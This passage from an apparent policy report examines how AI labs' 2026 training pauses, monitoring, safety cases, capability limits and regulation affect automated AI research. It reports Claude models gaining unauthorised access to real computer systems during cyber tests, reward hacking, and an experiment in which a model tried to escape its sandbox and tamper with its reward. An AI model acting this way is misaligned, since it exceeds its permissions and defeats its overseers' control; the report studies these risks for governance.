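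That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. These changes slowed both loops a little without any formal pause in training.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. It had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on these events, points out that neither company stopped completely. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around this time, presumably because it had finished training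 the model earlier.

Anthropic has since decided to delay the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company said it made this decision independently of any security incidents. Every later stage of the cycle has to wait for pretraining, so this delay could lengthen a cycle more than any of the others.

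### How much time the pauses added

OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days. If both had fully delayed the same six-month cycle, they would have lengthened it by about 14 per cent. Anthropic's six weeks would add about 23 per cent. These are upper limits for cycles of that length, because the labs kept doing other work that the next model needed.

The pauses did not stop research. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run was on hold for much of August, yet the company's active experimenters each ran a record number of experiments that month. Perhaps the delay freed some chips for smaller experiments. OpenAI still reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the number of experiments doesn't reveal whether the company would have learned more from the large run. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, in a year when the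 company froze its training environments for a month.

Monitoring slows research for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference they watch. If a lab with a fixed number of chips monitored all its AI researchers this way, it could run about 17 per cent fewer AI researchers (1/1.2 = 0.83). If labour contributes a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the lab would lose about 6 per cent of its research effort, as much as it would lose from a three-week pause every year. The loss would be larger if monitoring also took chips from experiments.

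Human reviewers may become a more serious limit. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. An automated review flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. If the loop speeds up and a lab doesn't add enough reviewers, it has to let the queue grow, check less carefully or hand the checking to AI. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. That would make checks faster, but their reliability would depend partly on the same kind of system they are meant to test.

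### Safety cases

Most of the 2026 pauses began after something had gone wrong. A safety case would require a lab to argue beforehand that its system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea earlier, during training. OpenAI argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as a distant goal because it is hard to predict how new abilities will appear in AI models. It also doubts that a safety case for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

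The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main guidelines. A lab should:

- remove training tasks that reward cheating, using both agents and human reviewers
- test its sandboxes (the closed environments that contain a model) by having partly trained models attack them
- store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them later
- monitor training live, with a system that can alert staff and pause a run automatically

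OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for its most urgent alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The time lost depends on how often the monitor is wrong. A lab that wants to avoid needless pauses has a reason to improve its monitor, but also to make it less sensitive.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A lab could therefore follow all of them and still hand the finished model to thousands of agents without a safety case for that use. OpenAI reviews internal deployment under separate procedures.

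### Limits on how fast capabilities can rise

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. A two-week check, by contrast, does not limit how much a lab can improve each new model.

Suppose a rule allowed a lab's models to double in capability at most once every six months. A lab that could double capability in two months would have to wait another four. Progress could remain exponential, but the doublings couldn't keep getting faster, whether the gains came from software or from new chips. The rule would greatly slow a fast loop but have little effect on a slow one.

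Finding a measure that a lab can't avoid is difficult. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, InfoCom reported on 1 December. Before crossing a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. OpenAI finds that this monitoring gets harder as models improve.

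OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it falls as the loss falls. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity values from different labs are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore keep improving its models through post-training, which allows some of the shortest cycles, without changing their perplexity. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

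Someone would have to check that labs obey any limit. Chan and colleagues propose that independent evaluators test models before internal deployment, or work inside some companies to audit or supervise research. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors, and with the federal agency that supervises national banks. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also calls for embedded evaluators. Even when evaluators have access, the public may not learn much, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed.

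A private body might set some of the standards. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

### How far the law reaches inside a lab

Existing law does little to slow the loop. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a lab's own research or don't specify what the lab must report. They cite California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cite two 2026 papers on the gap, Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* and Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*.

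OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet the Californian and European requirements. It covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, but only some of those it uses internally. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the company's separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. Those practices are voluntary, so OpenAI can change them without a legislature's approval.

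If a legal duty begins only when a lab releases a model, the lab can postpone the duty by keeping the model in-house. This would lose the lab revenue, so it makes sense mainly for a lab whose internal loop is strong enough to make up for the loss. The law would then have the least influence on the labs that are accelerating fastest.

Chan and colleagues propose that labs report how they decide to expand a model's use in research, how they oversee that use and what incidents occur. Reporting wouldn't slow the loop by itself, but governments could use the reports to decide when to act. Chan and colleagues also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, with help from the companies that run the data centres. Governments would need to arrange this in advance, since an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking.

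A badly designed rule could let a government misuse these powers to slow every company except one it favoured. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and it is a good reason to define in advance what would trigger a pause and who could challenge it.

### Competition, lost time and inherited faults

Voluntary commitments are fragile when rivals don't share them. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. It had always warned that it might drop such commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Both Anthropic and OpenAI still paused some of their training later that year, though competition may have helped keep those pauses short.

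OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. A pause of the same length sets a lab back further as the loop speeds up. Suppose two labs have equally good algorithms and one stops improving them for six weeks. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rival's will be about 1.13 times as efficient as the paused lab's by the end. If efficiency doubles every month, they will be about 2.6 times as efficient. A lab would therefore have the strongest reason not to pause during an intelligence explosion.

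Only a lab with a comfortable lead is free to wait. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic could hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic says the world would benefit if the industry adopted, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. OpenAI argues that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind.

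Pauses also delay any benefits from the models. Chan and colleagues expect faster AI progress to bring forward medical cures, possibly by years or decades. A single six-week pause would postpone later progress by about six weeks, which could matter to a patient who needs one of those cures, and repeated checks could add up to a much longer delay.

A fault that a lab misses can pass into later models. For example, a model that has learned to cheat may write practice tasks that reward cheating, or approve a bad experiment. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, could deliberately "poison" the development of their successors.

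To test how much harm faulty training can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Because the experiment used only faulty environments, it doesn't show what a normal training run would produce.

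The later a lab finds a fault, the more time it can lose. Anthropic lost only three days of training in February because it noticed the reward hacking early. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had not detected the same problem until late in training. If a lab found such a fault only after the model had helped train its successor, it might have to repeat months of work on both models.

Automation could make faults easier or harder to find. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI systems that do research leave detailed logs, which other AI systems can help people read. But automated research also produces more work to check, and people who no longer write the code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.
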